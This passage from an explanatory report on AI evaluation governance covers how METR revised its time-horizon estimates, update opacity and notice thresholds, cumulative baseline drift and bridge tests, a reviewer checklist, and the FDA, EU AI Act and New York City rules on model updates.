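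Only 14 of the 33 models have new estimates, partly because some were no longer available. METR had run two models on the new tasks in the old software before their providers withdrew them, which preserved a partial link.

### Linking the old and new scales

A trend can continue across a revision if a single factor converts the old estimates to the new scale. METR's horizon estimates changed by anywhere from −57% to +55%, so no single factor would work. METR instead combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. This "stitched" trend doubles every 196 days, the same as the old one.

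The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both trends share the three earliest points. The revision cut the estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by a third or more, and if it would have cut those of the earlier models as much, the stitched line starts too high. But for the trend since 2023, where METR has estimates on both scales, the revision shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a growth rate about 26% higher.

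METR made another correction within weeks. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. Removing it on 3 March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The figures in the table above predate this fix. METR didn't have to retest any models because it had kept the result of every attempt. Both versions of the measure remain on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with the code and raw data.

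The message model's October catch rate was 82% under the old mapping and 87% under the new one, so October links the two scales. A chart should show two lines that overlap in October, not one line from 90% to 87%. The five-point gap comes from only 15 hazards, so chance alone could make it anything from about 2.5 to 7.5 points. The team should therefore calculate both rates for several months before using the gap to convert figures between the scales.

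### When users can't tell why an answer changed

A record in the team's files doesn't help a reviewer who wonders why a message that would have scored 0.11 last week now scores 0.20. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses this problem, which Hatherley named in earlier work. Update opacity occurs when users can't say why a system's new version gives a different output for the same input. The information they need may not exist, be somewhere they can't reach in time, or be too technical for them to use.

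Their example is an invented system that advises doctors where to treat stroke patients. After an update to the hospital's scanners, the provider retrains the system on recent cases. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. Four days later, a doctor unaware of this change keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

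Telling users about every update would overwhelm them. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold. The provider measures the system on a fixed list of qualities when it enters use and after every update, and informs users when

Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

where m₀ is the set of measurements at the start, mₜ is the current set, Δ is the distance between them and ε is the threshold. One simple distance is the sum of the absolute changes. In the message example, the catch rate has moved by about 3 points since January and the share of flags that are real by about 9, a total of 12. With a threshold of 10, the team would have to tell its users.

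The form of the notice depends on the reader. Doctors would see a short banner, such as "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour", which they could tap to see a comparison. Managers would get a structured summary, and auditors would get the full record. Message reviewers might need only two sentences: "From 1 December, messages that used to score 0.11 will score 0.20. We expect about 60 more flags a month, and about a quarter of them will be real hazards."

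Ferrario and Hatherley also discuss two remedies from Hatherley's earlier work. One is to keep a system's documentation up to date throughout its life, and the other is to restrict updates so that behaviour stays the same where continuity matters. The choice of threshold for calling the site manager is a small example of the second, because the same messages still trigger a call.

Measuring from the original baseline can lead to missed or unnecessary notices. Suppose a system drifts 12 points from where it started, users adapt, and an update then brings it back to within 2 points. Its behaviour has changed sharply, but the rule requires no notice. Once a system is past the threshold, though, even trivial updates require one. It would be better to base notices on the distance from the behaviour users were last told about, and to keep the original baseline for review.

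The rule also depends on what the provider measures. If it measures only overall accuracy, the change for elderly stroke patients won't trigger a notice. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the measures and thresholds to each application, and they haven't tested whether notices help. They propose that users acknowledge each notice, but a doctor can see a notice and tap to acknowledge it without understanding it.

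### Small resets that add up

Documenting each correction properly isn't enough if every correction also becomes the new standard of comparison. Suppose the team replaces its fixed limit of 80% with a rule that the catch rate may be no more than three points below the latest baseline. It recalibrates five times, and each time the rate is two points lower:

| Reset | Catch rate | Below the previous baseline | Below January's |
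|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 86% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 84% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 82% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 80% | 2 points | 10 points |

Every reset passes and nobody has broken a rule, but the model now misses 40 of every 200 hazards instead of 20. If the change had been measured from January, the same three-point tolerance would have triggered an alarm at the second reset.

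Drift is also statistically easier to detect against the original baseline. By the formula used earlier, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 86 hazards, while detecting a fall from 90% to 88% would take about 1,850, or more than nine months of messages. A team that compares each version only with the previous one is looking for changes too small for it to detect.

Sometimes a team has to replace the baseline, for instance when the old test cases no longer resemble real ones. Lonkar proposes a "bridge test" for this, in which the new baseline version and the old one face the same fresh cases. If every bridge test passes, the total loss has a limit:

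current performance ≥ original performance − (ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ)

Here ε is the tolerance for the current version and each ρ is the tolerance for one change of baseline. In the example, five changes and the current version each have a tolerance of three points, so the team's rules allow a total loss of 18 points, which would bring the catch rate down to 72%. Calculating this total doesn't limit it, so the organisation should also cap it, for example at six points, and require the head of safety's approval to exceed the cap.

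The limit holds only if the measure and the kinds of case stay the same. When hazards or messages have changed, the team should test the current system on both January's saved messages and current ones, and compare each result with January's.

Lonkar supports the scheme with proofs and a simulation but did not test it on real agents. The scheme also needs a lot of data. With 5,000 test cases and another 5,000 to check the judge for each proposed update, it accepted only 53% to 76% of the beneficial updates. A small organisation can still adopt the fixed baseline and the bridge tests without the full statistical guarantee.

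NIST (2019) suggests that laboratories evaluate an instrument's calibration history as well as its latest result. The EPA requires a plant whose monitor is excessively inaccurate in two consecutive quarters to revise its procedures or modify or replace the monitor. An AI team could adopt a similar rule that requires it, after two corrections in the same direction, to look for a common cause before making a third.

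### A procedure for the reviewer

The reviewer should be someone who didn't make the correction. NIST's procedure includes a checklist for reviewing calibration certificates and calls for objective evidence of the review, such as a marked-up copy. For an AI system, three checks would find most of the serious problems.

The reviewer picks one figure, such as October's 87%, and recomputes it from the saved scores, the labels and the mapping. Applying the mapping should put 260 of the 300 hazards at or above 0.20. The reviewer should choose the figure without warning, because the team may have prepared its best-documented one. Recomputing one figure can reveal a mistake that affects all of them, such as a wrong denominator, but will usually miss an isolated mistake. If a tenth of a long list of figures are wrong, checking one at random finds an error 10% of the time, and checking ten finds at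 least one 65% of the time.

The reviewer also needs to know which choices went into the calculation. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered the estimate to 9 hours, because occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. The estimate fell even though this change can only improve the model's record. Excluding public tasks lowered it to about 7 hours. METR also considers it reasonable to use only the private tasks, so a reviewer who gets a different number may have used a different method rather than found an error.

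A reviewer can check a recalibration by tracing one claim through every change. For the claim "catches 90% of hazards", the reviewer lists each later change to the model, judge, definition, mapping and threshold, and looks for results on the same cases before and after it. The figure fell from 90% in January to 82% in October under the old mapping, then rose to 87% under the new one. The eight-point fall came with the cut in maintenance, and the five-point gain came from reading more messages. If a change lacks results on the same cases from before and after it, figures from the two periods aren't comparable. The reviewer should also search for documents from after 1 August that still quote 90%. If a 2027 budget relies on that figure, the correction hasn't reached the people who need it.

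Comparing the current system with the original baseline is the check that would catch the five small resets. The reviewer should get January's figures from the original file, because the latest correction record may quote a later baseline.

A reviewer should also check the dates. A tolerance set after the result was known, or an approval dated after the installation, suggests that the team wrote the record to justify a decision it had already made.

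### What the law requires

Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer writes the plan before making the changes, so the plan can't contain the test results. Those go into the manufacturer's own quality records, so a hospital may learn that an update took place without seeing how the old and new versions performed on the same patients.

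These manufacturers also have a duty to check earlier results. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) made the international quality standard ISO 13485 part of US regulations, effective 2 February 2026. As MedDeviceGuide points out, this gives legal force to a clause on measuring equipment. A manufacturer that finds its measuring equipment out of tolerance must "assess and record the validity of previous measuring results". Whether an automated judge counts as measuring equipment is debatable, but a manufacturer that relies on one to test its device has the same reason to check its earlier results.

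The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release and keep technical documentation. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". That is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A recalibration can therefore stay within the rules and still change how people should read the scores. The Act requires records of such changes, but Ferrario and Hatherley think it doesn't settle how to make them understandable to different users.

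The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk requirements. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so providers need to check the date for their own type of system.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that substantially assists or replaces decisions about hiring and promotion. As enacted, it bars employers from using such a tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year, and requires them to publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law doesn't require a new audit when the tool is updated, or results from before and after the change. An employer could recalibrate its tool a week after the audit and display the old figures for most of a year. Facchini's proposal to require a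 new audit when the model changes would close this gap, if the employer finds out about the change.
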